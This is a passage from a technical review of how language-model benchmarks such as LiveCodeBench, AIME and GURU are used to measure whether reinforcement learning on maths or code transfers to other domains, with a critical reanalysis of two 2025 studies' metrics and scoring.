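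The dates also help expose contamination. A DeepSeek base model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month the model was released. The best explanation is that its training data included the earlier LeetCode problems. If the later problems had just been harder, other models' scores should have dropped too, but those of GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 models stayed fairly level. Scores on AtCoder problems were also fairly stable from month to month. Monthly LeetCode scores are noisy because there were only about 18 problems a month, but a fall from 60% to almost nothing is far too large to be chance.

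A transfer study needs a window of contest problems that starts after all of the model's training data, including the data for RLVR. If problems from the window were in the RLVR data, they would raise the model's score after RLVR but not before it, and the difference would look like a transfer gain.

### Hidden tests and other tasks

Each problem has about 17 hidden tests, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. AtCoder publishes its tests, but LeetCode does not, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs that generate suitable inputs. A wrong program can pass if the tests are too few or too weak. On HumanEval, an older set of short Python exercises, another team's extra tests lowered some models' scores by up to 8%.

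HumanEval scores can also be a poor guide to performance on contest problems. A 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on the version of HumanEval with extra tests, but 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Jain and colleagues found this pattern mainly in fine-tuned open models and suspect that these models overfit to HumanEval. A gain on HumanEval, like the 24-point rise after maths training described at the start, is therefore weak evidence of better programming unless a test such as LiveCodeBench confirms it.

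LiveCodeBench includes three tasks besides writing a program from a description:

- **Self-repair:** the model gets its own failed program and the error, and has to fix it.
- **Code execution:** the model gets a program and an input, and has to work out the output.
- **Test output prediction:** the model gets a problem description and an input, but no program, and has to work out the output.

The last two are useful for studying transfer because the model doesn't have to write any code. If maths training raises these scores but not the score for writing programs, the model has probably become better at following a procedure step by step. However, Jain and colleagues tested pretrained models only on writing programs, because those models did not easily follow the format of the other tasks. If a study starts RLVR from a pretrained model, much of any gain on those other tasks could come from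 learning the format.

### Why the version and the dates both matter

Scores reported on "LiveCodeBench v6" can come from different sets of problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the name for 454 problems from August 2024 to May 2025. *Agents that Matter* (2026) counts 443 problems in versions 4 to 6 together, from August 2023 to April 2025, so its set has fewer problems despite covering about twice as long a period. Abdin and colleagues give only dates, August 2024 to January 2025.

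The choice of date window affects both difficulty and contamination. Mistral's code model Codestral scored 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. If the starting model were tested on the first window and the trained model on the second, a gain of about eight points could be hidden. This is easy to avoid within a single study, but comparisons with published scores often involve different windows. A usable report gives the version, the first and last contest dates, the number of problems and the token limit.

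The best models have saturated LiveCodeBench. *BenchEvolver* (2026) reports that they solve more than 90% of the benchmark's problems on average and more than 99% of the easy ones. Artificial Analysis removed LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 from its main index in January 2026, according to VentureBeat. Researchers still use LiveCodeBench to test smaller models, as in *MAS-OPD* (September 2026), and it can still show gains in those models. In the *BenchEvolver* experiments, reinforcement learning on programming problems raised the score of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, by 8.7 points on the hard problems in version 6.

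Two harder successors are in use. LiveCodeBench Pro takes problems from Codeforces, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the International Collegiate Programming Contest. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) cites the benchmark's original finding that the best model solved 53% of medium problems and no hard ones, but that result predates the current models. LiveCodeBench-Plus, from *BenchEvolver*, has 91 problems, and leading models scored between 27.5% and 62.6% on it.

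### AIME and other contests

Each year, AIME has two papers of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. This makes grading simple, and a random guess is right only about once in a thousand tries. A drawback is that models trained on maths have usually practised giving this kind of answer, while models trained on code or logic puzzles may not have, and could lose points for how they format their answers.

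The Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is harder than AIME and allows fractions, roots and other expressions as answers. The top 1% of human contestants scored 84.4% on AIME in 2025 and 66.8% on HMMT. Grading HMMT requires a program that recognises equivalent expressions, such as 1/√2 and √2/2. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests, built one. When the program can't parse an answer, MathArena asks the model to rewrite it in the right form, which removes much of the gain from learning the answer format.

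New contests supply fresh problems every year, but their difficulty varies. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this using human results. If contestants at a given percentile scored 60% one year and 50% the next, a model that scored 60% in the first year should score about 50% in the second. A larger drop suggests that the model had seen the first exam. By this standard, many models scored 10 to 20 points too high on AIME 2024 compared with AIME 2025, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points too high. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, perhaps because it is less well known and less likely to be in training data.

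This correction assumes that a change in difficulty affects models and people alike, which may not be true of every problem. But a failure of that assumption would not easily explain why the discrepancy was so much larger on AIME than on HMMT. For a transfer study, the safest choice is to give the starting model and the trained model the same recent exam, so that differences between years don't affect the comparison.

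AIME scores are also noisy. Abdin and colleagues found that repeating a five-run average could change it by 5 to 10 points, so pooling several contests is better than relying on one.

### MATH-500 and OlympiadBench

MATH-500 is a fixed sample of 500 problems from the older MATH collection. It is larger and easier than AIME, so weak models can show progress on it. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues described MATH as largely saturated, but small models still have some room to improve. The maths-trained Qwen3-4B model, for example, reached 79.8%. The problems have been online for years, though, and some Qwen models appear to have memorised many of them.

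OlympiadBench, from 2024, takes harder problems from olympiads in maths and science. The problems are in two languages and some include images, so a score means little unless the paper names the subset it used. Its problems also come from past competitions, so Balunovic and colleagues raise the same concern about contamination.

Neither set gets new problems each year. They are most useful for comparison with earlier papers, and a gain on them needs support from a newer exam.

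### Maths tests after AIME

By late 2026 AIME could no longer separate the best models. In MathArena's results as of September, listed in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on AIME 2026, and they scored 98.5% and 95.5% respectively on HMMT. MathArena has retired both contests from its active list. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) say that the two contests are now mainly useful for testing smaller models and as a standard measure of new methods. Most transfer studies test smaller models or new methods, so AIME 2026 remains a reasonable choice for them.

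MathArena's first successor was Apex, a set of 12 problems from 2025 contests that four leading models failed on every attempt. A companion set, Apex Shortlist, has 48 problems that one or more of those models solved at least once. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model released in August, uses both sets, along with AIME 2026 and the first round of the Korean Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5.5 has since reached 80% on Apex and 98% on the shortlist.

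The making of Apex revealed a weakness in choosing problems because models fail them. At a late stage the set had 24 problems, but closer checking showed that half had flaws that made them unsolvable. Every model fails an unsolvable problem, so this kind of selection collects faulty problems along with hard ones. The same risk applies to LiveCodeBench-Plus. *BenchEvolver* used a separate model to check the new problems, and that model judged 90% to 98% of them valid, depending on which model had written them.

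MathArena now concentrates on research mathematics. Its ArXivMath set consists of questions drawn from recent papers, each with a single final answer. MathArena releases a new edition most months and retires each one after three. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4% on the October edition, while the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 45.7%. The set is probably too hard for the small models in most transfer studies. Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on almost 6,000 questions and answers produced from older papers by the same methods, and its ArXivMath score rose by only 2.8 points.

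### Two ways to keep a test fresh

AIME and LiveCodeBench add new problems over time, so evaluators can use ones published after a model's training data was collected. ZebraLogic's program can generate new puzzles at any time. Both methods make it unlikely that a model has memorised the exact question, but they don't guarantee that the kind of question is new to it.

The main risk with dated problems is that contest writers reuse ideas. Balunovic and colleagues searched online for earlier versions of the 2025 problems and found similar ones for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. Most of these were among the easier problems, and the researchers judged that the overlap did not affect the overall results. Dated tests also expire, because a problem that is new to this year's models may be in next year's training data.

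Researchers can generate as many problems as they need and control their size. But puzzles from one generator share clue types, wording and layout, which a model can learn. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a system of two linked language models trained on logic grid puzzles from the researchers' own generator. The system solved 93.2% of 1,000 fresh puzzles from that generator but only 64.7% of ZebraLogic puzzles, which have different formatting and categories. A score on fresh puzzles can therefore overstate how well a skill transfers, even if none of them duplicates a training puzzle. Even the ZebraLogic score measures transfer only from one set of grid puzzles to another.

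Checking for duplicates does not show that a test set is out-of-domain. ZebraLogic-Hard's 30,000 training puzzles and 500 test puzzles were generated with different random seeds, and a check found no exact duplicates between them. The test set is therefore held out, but it is still in-domain for any model trained on those 30,000 puzzles.

*BenchEvolver* generates new problems from human-written ones. A language model first changes the solution to an existing LiveCodeBench problem so that the old method no longer works, then writes a new description and tests to match. A brute-force program, written from the description alone, helps check that the description and solution agree. The new problems vary more than a fixed puzzle template allows, and expert reviewers found that they cover a wider range of algorithms than the originals. Because they still derive from public contest problems, they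 are a harder in-domain test for a model trained on code, and they test transfer only if the model was not trained on code.

### Deciding what counts as transfer

The label on a training run is not enough to decide which of these tests are out-of-domain. Abdin and colleagues used only maths problems for reinforcement learning, but they had first given Phi-4 supervised fine-tuning on more than 1.4 million prompts, some of them about coding. Their final model scored more than 25 points higher than the original Phi-4 on LiveCodeBench, and so did the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. The right baseline for measuring transfer from maths is therefore the fine-tuned model, not the original Phi-4.

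Test conditions can also change which domain a benchmark tests. Since August 2026, models taking ArXivMath have been able to write and run Python programs. A model trained on code could therefore score higher because it programs better, even if its mathematical reasoning hasn't changed. AIME without tools is a cleaner test of transfer from code to maths.

Gains on several of these benchmarks are not fully independent evidence. Lin and colleagues found that model rankings on ZebraLogic are similar to those on MATH and LiveCodeBench, and concluded that logical reasoning is closely related to other kinds of reasoning. Balunovic and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.8 between AIME, HMMT and a third maths contest. The correlations between LiveCodeBench's four tasks were all above 0.88.

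ZebraLogic scores tend to rise with maths scores, so a maths-trained model's gain on ZebraLogic is weaker evidence of a general improvement in reasoning than an equal gain on a test that ranks models differently. However, these correlations come from comparing models that differ in size, data and training, and a much stronger model will usually score higher on all of these tests. The correlations therefore do not establish that training one model on maths will raise its logic score, which can only be measured by comparing its scores before and after training.

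## Comparisons of released models, and why two of them disagree

Researchers can look for transfer without training anything by comparing models that other teams have released with their starting models. Two studies from 2025 did this and then ran their own training experiments. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning on maths transfers well to other subjects, while SFT on maths often makes a model worse at them. Hu and colleagues concluded that gains from RLVR mostly stay within the training domain and domains that need similar reasoning.

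The two comparisons disagree much less in their scores than in their conclusions. Huan and colleagues' headline figures depend heavily on two benchmarks where the starting model scored implausibly low, while Hu and colleagues' main negative result depends heavily on one set of financial questions.

### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models on twelve benchmarks in three groups:

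- **Maths:** AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and the English maths problems from OlympiadBench.
- **Other reasoning:** GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench (multiple-choice questions about planning) and HeadQA (exams for healthcare specialists).
- **Non-reasoning:** CoQA (a conversation about a passage), IFEval (instructions that a program can check), HaluEval (spotting invented claims) and MC-TACO (common sense about time, such as how long an event usually lasts).

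For each benchmark they computed a relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the starting model's score. A rise from 10% to 20% is a relative gain of 100%, and a rise from 50% to 60% is one of 20%. They averaged these gains within each group and compared the result with maths:

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain in the group) / (average relative gain in maths)

An index of 50 means that scores in the group rose half as much as maths scores, relative to where each started. Any index above zero counts as transfer.

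They published indices for 15 models, including one they had trained themselves. All six RLVR models and eight of the nine SFT models had a positive index for other reasoning. The two types of model differed in the non-reasoning group, where five of the six RLVR models had a positive index and all nine SFT models had a negative one.

Much of that contrast could come from the starting models. All six RLVR models started from purely pretrained models, but seven of the nine SFT models started from chat models, which had higher scores and so more room to fall. For example, the SFT model OpenThinker2-7B and the RLVR model SimpleRL-7B had similar IFEval scores after training, 47.7% and 48.4%. OpenThinker2-7B's score counts as a loss of 32 points because it started from a chat model that scored 80.0%, while SimpleRL-7B's counts as a gain of 1 point over a pretrained model. Among the larger models,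 the SFT model LIMO-32B scored higher than the RLVR model DAPO-Qwen-32B on all four non-reasoning tests.

The index also behaves badly when a starting score is close to zero. An RLVR version of Llama-3.1-8B has a non-reasoning index of +76.1. Its CoQA score rose from 0.2% to 0.7%, which is a relative gain of 250%. It got worse on two of the other three tests, and without CoQA its index would be about −15. (The starting model scored zero on both AIME exams, where a relative gain has no value. The published figure comes out if one skips them.)

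Large maths gains can hide a loss in the same way. DAPO-Qwen-32B fell from 83.8% to 59.8% on IFEval and from 52.1% to 25.5% on HaluEval, but its published index is only −6.8.

### The same maths problems with RLVR and with SFT

In a controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues avoided the problem of different starting models by training one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in three ways on about 47,000 maths problems. RLVR training ran for 140 steps, with 16 sampled answers per problem. The two SFT versions were trained to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, one with its long "thinking" text and one without it.

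| Benchmark | Starting model | RLVR | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
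| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The RLVR model improved on all twelve tests. This is the best evidence in the study, and it doesn't depend on the index.

The index makes the transfer look larger than it was. The RLVR model's relative gains in maths were 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 175.9%. Its gains in the non-reasoning group were 182% on CoQA and 9%, 1% and 14% on the other three benchmarks, an average of 51.6%. The published index of 29.3 is the second average as a percentage of the first. Without CoQA, the non-reasoning average drops to 8.2% and the index to about 5.

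ACPBench has an even stronger effect on the other-reasoning index, as a recalculation from the scores above shows:

| Index | RLVR | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning, published | 79.6 | 68.6 | 741.5 |
| Other reasoning, recalculated | 83.9 | 85.7 | 741.5 |
| Other reasoning, without ACPBench | 15.0 | −0.5 | −24.9 |
| Non-reasoning, published | 29.3 | −41.2 | −250.2 |
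| Non-reasoning, without CoQA | 4.6 | −37.4 | −246.7 |

Two of the published other-reasoning indices do not match the scores. The 68.6 for SFT with thinking equals that model's ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. Huan and colleagues also give the RLVR model's average on the four other-reasoning tests as 60.0, but the scores average 51.0.

With the recalculated figures, SFT with thinking is slightly ahead of RLVR on other reasoning. SFT without thinking has an index nine times as high as RLVR's, mainly because it improved so little at maths that the formula divides by a small number. This ranking depends on one benchmark, since removing ACPBench reverses the order and leaves RLVR as the only method with a positive index.

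The starting model's ACPBench score of 10.7% is also hard to believe, because it is worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions. The scorer probably failed to parse most of the answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.3% for the same starting model. From that baseline, a final score of 65.4% would be a relative gain of 20% instead of 511%.

### Did SFT make the model forget?

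Huan and colleagues interpret the SFT models' low non-reasoning scores as forgetting. Their own results for Qwen3-14B, the finished chat model from the same family, suggest another cause for some of the losses. Users can switch its thinking on or off, and the choice changed its scores drastically:

| | CoQA | IFEval | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 44.1 | 90.5 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking on | 2.6 | 42.9 | 5.5 |
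| SFT model, thinking | 1.7 | 42.3 | 2.3 |

The chat model probably still can follow instructions when it thinks, but scores lower because the scorer treats the thinking text as part of the answer or because the model reaches its token limit before it answers. The SFT model trained to think has almost the same three scores, so it may have the same problem.

One of the published examples fits this explanation. The prompt is a request for a resignation email, with an instruction to repeat the request before writing anything else. The SFT model began "Okay, so I need to write an email", which broke that instruction, and then continued for more than 3,000 tokens without making progress. A user would find this answer useless, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to write an email.

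Thinking text can't explain all of the SFT models' lower scores. The SFT model trained without it also fell to 41.4% on IFEval and 3.3% on HaluEval, while the chat model with thinking off did well on both. LiveCodeBench scores fell by 6 to 8 points in both SFT models. SFT did some damage here, though probably less than the indices suggest.

### Reinforcement learning or self-generated answers

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. They measured this with KL divergence, which is larger the more a model's next-word probabilities have changed. On IFEval prompts, the divergence was 0.019 for the RLVR model and 0.283 for the SFT model without thinking. The abstract of a later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* narrows the claim, identifying *on-policy* training, in which the model learns from answers it has sampled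 itself, as the key to transfer, whether the signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning.

The amount of data also differed. RLVR sampled 16 answers to each of 512 problems per step, or about 1.1 million answers over 140 steps, while the SFT models saw roughly one answer per problem. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by training Qwen2.5-7B on maths and evaluating it on twelve benchmarks from other areas. SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse than RLVR on these benchmarks. SFT did about as well as RLVR when it was given as many answers as RLVR had sampled, about 138,000 including wrong ones. SFT on a mixture of 90% answers from the RLVR-trained model and 10% from a stronger model did better than RLVR.

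This weakens the claim that SFT cannot transfer, but it doesn't make RLVR unnecessary, since most of the answers in the best mixture came from a model trained with RLVR. The size of the transfer is also uncertain. RLVR raised the average on the twelve benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8, but MMLU-Pro alone accounts for 3 of those 10 points. Its score rose from 9.2%, again below the 11% expected from guessing, to 45.7%.

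Training time also matters. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the weak transfer from SFT with a short training run but got a different result with a longer one. The safest conclusion from Huan and colleagues' experiment is that RLVR transferred better than a short run of SFT on another model's answers.

### Hu and colleagues' audit of 18 models

Hu and colleagues began with 466 models whose descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, mentioned reasoning. They confirmed that 31 had gone through reinforcement learning. They then chose 12 small models from the 31, all with public training data and starting models that could already follow instructions, and added related models to reach 18. They ran every model and its starting model on 16 benchmarks covering maths, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning". The benchmarks in the last domain are PubMedQA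 and MedQA (medicine), LegalBench (law), FinBench (finance) and TabFact (checking statements against a table).

For each domain they computed a pooled gain, which is the average gain with the weighting by questions and runs described earlier, and an odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ N·R·A₁(1 − A₀) / Σ N·R·A₀(1 − A₁)

N is the number of questions in a benchmark, R the number of runs, A₁ the trained model's accuracy and A₀ the starting model's. For a single benchmark, the odds ratio is the trained model's odds of a correct answer divided by the starting model's, so a value above 1 means improvement. A rise from 50% to 60% gives (0.6 / 0.4) / (0.5 / 0.5) = 1.5. The same gain in points produces a larger odds ratio near the top of the scale than in the middle. A rise from 90% to 95% gives 2.1, although it is only half as many points.

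On average, the 18 models gained 2.87 points in their training domains and lost 3.19 points outside them, but results varied widely in both cases. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their training domain. Two models from one family, the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder, gained 30.1 and 25.0 points in code, their training domain. Without these two, the models lost an average of 0.2 points in their training domains and 3.7 points outside them. The audit therefore still supports the finding that models got worse outside their training domains, but it gives little evidence of large gains inside them.

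### Scores below guessing

The two large gains mostly reflect starting models whose answers the scorers could not parse. The 7-billion-parameter starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, solved 49.6% of the competition problems in MATH-500 but only 11.4% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. On MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, it solved 0.5% and the trained version solved 76.8%. Lack of ability does not explain such a low MBPP score from a model that can solve competition maths problems.

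Unreadable answers can also produce a false loss. Skywork-o1-Open, a model trained on maths and code, fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, where guessing between the two possible answers scores about 50%. This drop contributed to the model's out-of-domain loss of 26.4 points.

Hu and colleagues write that Fino1-8B, trained on financial questions, fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, but their full results list 32.6% and 12.8%, so the decimal points in the text seem to be misplaced. Even 12.8% is too low to be explained by poor medical reasoning alone, because PubMedQA questions take "yes", "no" or "maybe" and guessing would score about 33%. A parsing failure may therefore explain part of the drop.

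### Do repeated runs count as independent?

Hu and colleagues ran AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, an easier US contest, 16 times each. In their significance test, they treat the 480 answers to AIME's 30 questions as independent.

Treating 16 runs on 30 questions as 480 independent answers is reasonable for a claim about those 30 questions alone, because each run samples a new answer. But a question that is beyond the model will produce 16 failures, so the answers are not independent evidence about contest maths in general. At an accuracy of 30%, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is 2.1 points for 480 independent answers and 8.4 points for 30. The standard error for the wider claim lies between these figures, and is closer to 8.4 the more consistently the model passes or fails each question.

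This mostly affects confidence in the maths results. Hu and colleagues ran the benchmarks that showed losses in law, medicine and finance only once, so repetition did not inflate the significance of those losses.

### Training on one domain at a time

For their controlled study, Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B separately on 40,000 problems from each of the three domains. They also repeated the maths run starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table shows changes in percentage points on 11 of the 16 benchmarks.

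| Benchmark | Qwen, maths | Qwen, code | Qwen, knowledge | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +4.2 | −4.7 | +1.0 | +3.6 |
| MATH-500 | +2.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +7.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | +2.8 | −1.7 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| HumanEval | +3.7 | −12.2 | −6.1 | +3.6 |
| MBPP | +4.0 | +6.6 | +1.9 | −16.6 |
| BigCodeBench | −0.3 | +14.1 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| PubMedQA | +2.0 | +4.6 | +2.0 | +5.1 |
| MedQA | −2.8 | −3.9 | −4.0 | +33.4 |
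| TabFact | +1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 | +10.9 |
| LegalBench | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| FinBench | −7.3 | −4.8 | −10.6 | +1.5 |

In the pooled results, the maths-trained Qwen model gained 3.13 points in maths and lost 1.81 points elsewhere, and both changes were statistically significant. Yet it improved on 8 of the 12 out-of-domain benchmarks, and weighting those 12 equally gives an average gain of 0.5 points. The pooled out-of-domain figure is negative mainly because the model lost 7.3 points on FinBench, which must hold a large share of the questions. Its law score did not change, and it improved on one medical test and got worse on the other.

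The FinBench score also fell after training on code, and it fell most after training on knowledge questions. Because the score fell regardless of the training data, the drop is not good evidence about transfer from maths. It may have more to do with how any reinforcement learning changed this starting model's answers, for example in length or layout.

Hu and colleagues also found that longer maths training widened the gap. The pooled change was +1.7 points in maths and −0.3 elsewhere after 100 steps, and +4.7 and −1.5 after 1,200 steps. FinBench is again a likely cause of the decline elsewhere, since its score fell from 50.0% after half an epoch to 46.9% after two (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while LegalBench stayed at 58.5%.

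The Llama model gained 6.47 points in maths and 1.41 points elsewhere, and its out-of-domain odds ratio of 1.06 was significantly above 1. Hu and colleagues still count this run as support for their conclusion because the gap between the two gains (5.06 points) was about the same as for Qwen (4.94). But the gap measures whether training helps more inside the domain than outside it, which hardly anyone would dispute. The test of transfer is whether out-of-domain performance improved, and it did. That improvement may not reflect better reasoning, though. Maths training is unlikely to teach a model enough medicine to raise its MedQA score by 33 points, so much of that gain probably comes from clearer answers.

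### Structured and unstructured reasoning

Hu and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning. *Structured* reasoning follows fixed logical steps with exact rules, as in maths and code. *Unstructured* reasoning requires knowledge of the world, interpretation and tolerance of ambiguity, as when a lawyer works out what a long contract requires. In their audit, models trained on maths, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points on maths and 5.8 on code but lost 0.3 on knowledge questions.

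They tested the distinction by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark questions and GPT-4o label each step of Claude's reasoning, for instance as planning, calculation or checking. They then compared the mix of steps between domains with the Jeffreys divergence, Σ (p − q) ln(p/q), where p and q are the shares of each kind of step in the two domains. The divergence, which is zero when the mixes are identical, was 0.18 between maths and code, 0.29 between maths and knowledge questions, and 0.69 between code and knowledge questions.

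These numbers support grouping maths with code, but they don't support a sharp line between structured and unstructured reasoning, because maths is much closer to the knowledge questions than code is. The measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why maths training helped code more than the reverse, or why knowledge training improved maths scores when maths training did not improve knowledge scores. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning contains the elements of structured reasoning. That would fit the second pattern, but the knowledge-trained model got worse in its own domain, which is odd if it had learned a more general skill.

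The Llama run does not fit the distinction well either. After maths training, the model's scores rose on four of the five knowledge benchmarks and fell by 16.6 points on MBPP, a coding test. The distinction is a reasonable hypothesis about which domains are close to each other, but the evidence for it comes mostly from one small starting model and an audit with serious scoring problems.

### What audits of released models cannot show

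Even with perfect scoring, an audit can't isolate the effect of RLVR, because released models differ from their starting models in other ways too. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B is an extreme case. Hu and colleagues list its reinforcement-learning domain as instruction following and compare it with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The AIME 2024 score rose from 2.9% to 56.2%, and other training between the two releases is a far more likely cause than transfer from instruction following to contest maths. The audit's finding that training on unstructured domains helps maths is based partly on this score.

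Recipes also vary among models with the same starting point and training domain. DeepScaleR and STILL-3 are both maths-trained versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Outside maths, DeepScaleR gained 1.7 points and STILL-3 lost 1.3. This 3-point difference is about as large as the average effect in the audit. Five of the 18 models share this starting model, so an unusually high or low score for it would shift all five comparisons.

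For these reasons, *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) avoids released models and trains SFT and RLVR versions of the same starting models on identical data. Like Huan and colleagues, it finds that RLVR preserves abilities outside maths better than SFT does. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds that RLVR does less damage than SFT, but its absolute gains outside maths are limited.

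Users can still learn from an audit whether one released model is better than another at legal questions, whatever the cause. An audit can also show that a pattern is common enough to be worth testing. Both teams used their audits for this second purpose, so their controlled experiments should be the main evidence.

### Why the conclusions differ

The different starting models explain much of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues started from a purely pretrained model, and its average maths score rose 26 points, from 27.7% to 53.8%. Hu and colleagues' main starting model had already learned long step-by-step reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and RLVR added only about 3 points in maths. Such a small gain leaves little to transfer, and noise can hide whatever does transfer. But format gains are likely to be larger in a pretrained model, so they may account for more of Huan and colleagues'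 gains outside maths.

The two studies' benchmarks barely overlap. Huan and colleagues did not test legal or financial questions, and Hu and colleagues did not test graduate-level science, planning or instruction following. On the subjects both tested, their results roughly agree. Maths training raised LiveCodeBench scores in both studies, by 10.9 and 2.8 points. Medical scores changed little in either. HeadQA rose 2.6 points in one study, while PubMedQA rose 2.0 points and MedQA fell 2.8 in the other.

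The metrics also widen the gap between the two results. Huan and colleagues used relative gains, which magnify improvements from low starting scores and so favoured their RLVR model. Hu and colleagues pooled results by number of questions, which gave FinBench a large influence. With simple averages in percentage points, and without ACPBench and CoQA, Huan and colleagues' RLVR model gained 6.8 points outside maths, about a quarter of its maths gain. Hu and colleagues' maths-trained Qwen model gained 0.5 points outside maths, about a sixth of its average maths gain of 2.9 points. The 0.5-point gain is too small to distinguish from zero, but the two experiments no longer show opposite effects.

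Cheng, Huang and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment as Huan and colleagues, with the same starting model and about the same maths problems. Their RLVR model improved on all four of the other-reasoning benchmarks, by 4.9 points on GPQA-Diamond, 5.9 on LiveCodeBench, 11.8 on ACPBench and 0.9 on HeadQA. Among the non-reasoning tests, CoQA rose by 41.8 points and MC-TACO by 13.5, but IFEval and HaluEval each fell by almost 7, whereas both had risen slightly in Huan and colleagues' experiment. Applying the index formula to the new scores gives a non-reasoning index of about 125 with CoQA and −1 without it, although one of the maths benchmarks differs between the two experiments.

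Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave the same maths training to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a chat model from Google. It gained only 2.5 points on AIME 2024 and lost 2.2 on GPQA-Diamond, 4.3 on ACPBench and 8.4 on MC-TACO, though it gained 26.3 on CoQA. Outside maths, the results for a pretrained Qwen model resemble those of Huan and colleagues on reasoning tests, while the results for Gemma, which was already post-trained, look more like the small, mixed changes that Hu and colleagues found.

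## Experiments that train on one domain and test on the others

Researchers can avoid the drawbacks of auditing released models by training several copies of one starting model themselves. They train each copy on problems from a different domain, keeping the algorithm and the amount of training the same. They then test every copy on every domain, so two results in the same column of the transfer matrix should differ only because of the training problems.

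Several teams have trained models on one domain and tested them on others, and their results conflict. After maths training, HumanEval scores rose by 54 points in one run and fell by 46 in another. Differences in starting models, prompts and scoring probably explain most of the disagreement.

### The six domains of GURU

The broadest of these experiments uses GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems that Cheng and colleagues assembled in six domains: maths, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. The logic problems include grid puzzles, ordering puzzles and ARC-AGI tasks, in which the model must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In the simulation problems, the model reads a Python program and, without running it, predicts its output or finds an input that would produce a given output.

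For the transfer matrix, they drew 3,000 problems at random from each domain and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on each set. Every run used the group-based algorithm that DeepSeek used to train R1, with 16 answers per problem and a reward of 1 or 0 for each answer.

Maths, code and science scores rose after training on almost any domain, but logic, simulation and table scores improved clearly only after training on their own domain. The pattern was similar for a 32-billion-parameter starting model. Another copy, trained on all 18,000 problems together, did about as well on each test as the copy trained only on that test's domain, and sometimes better, so the 15,000 problems from other domains did little visible harm.

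Transfer also depended on the difficulty of the test. Training on other domains readily raised scores on MATH-500, HumanEval and MBPP, but it helped much less on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, which are harder tests of maths and code.

### Colours and checkpoints

The main heat map can exaggerate the contrast between domains, because its colours show only where each score falls between the lowest and highest in its column. Suppose a starting model scores 5% on a logic test, and four trained copies score 10%, 14%, 15% and 60%. The first three get cold colours, although each at least doubled the starting score. If four copies score 70%, 72%, 73% and 74% on a coding test, the same colour range covers a spread of only 4 points. Cheng and colleagues also published a matrix of absolute gains over the starting model, which is safer to read.

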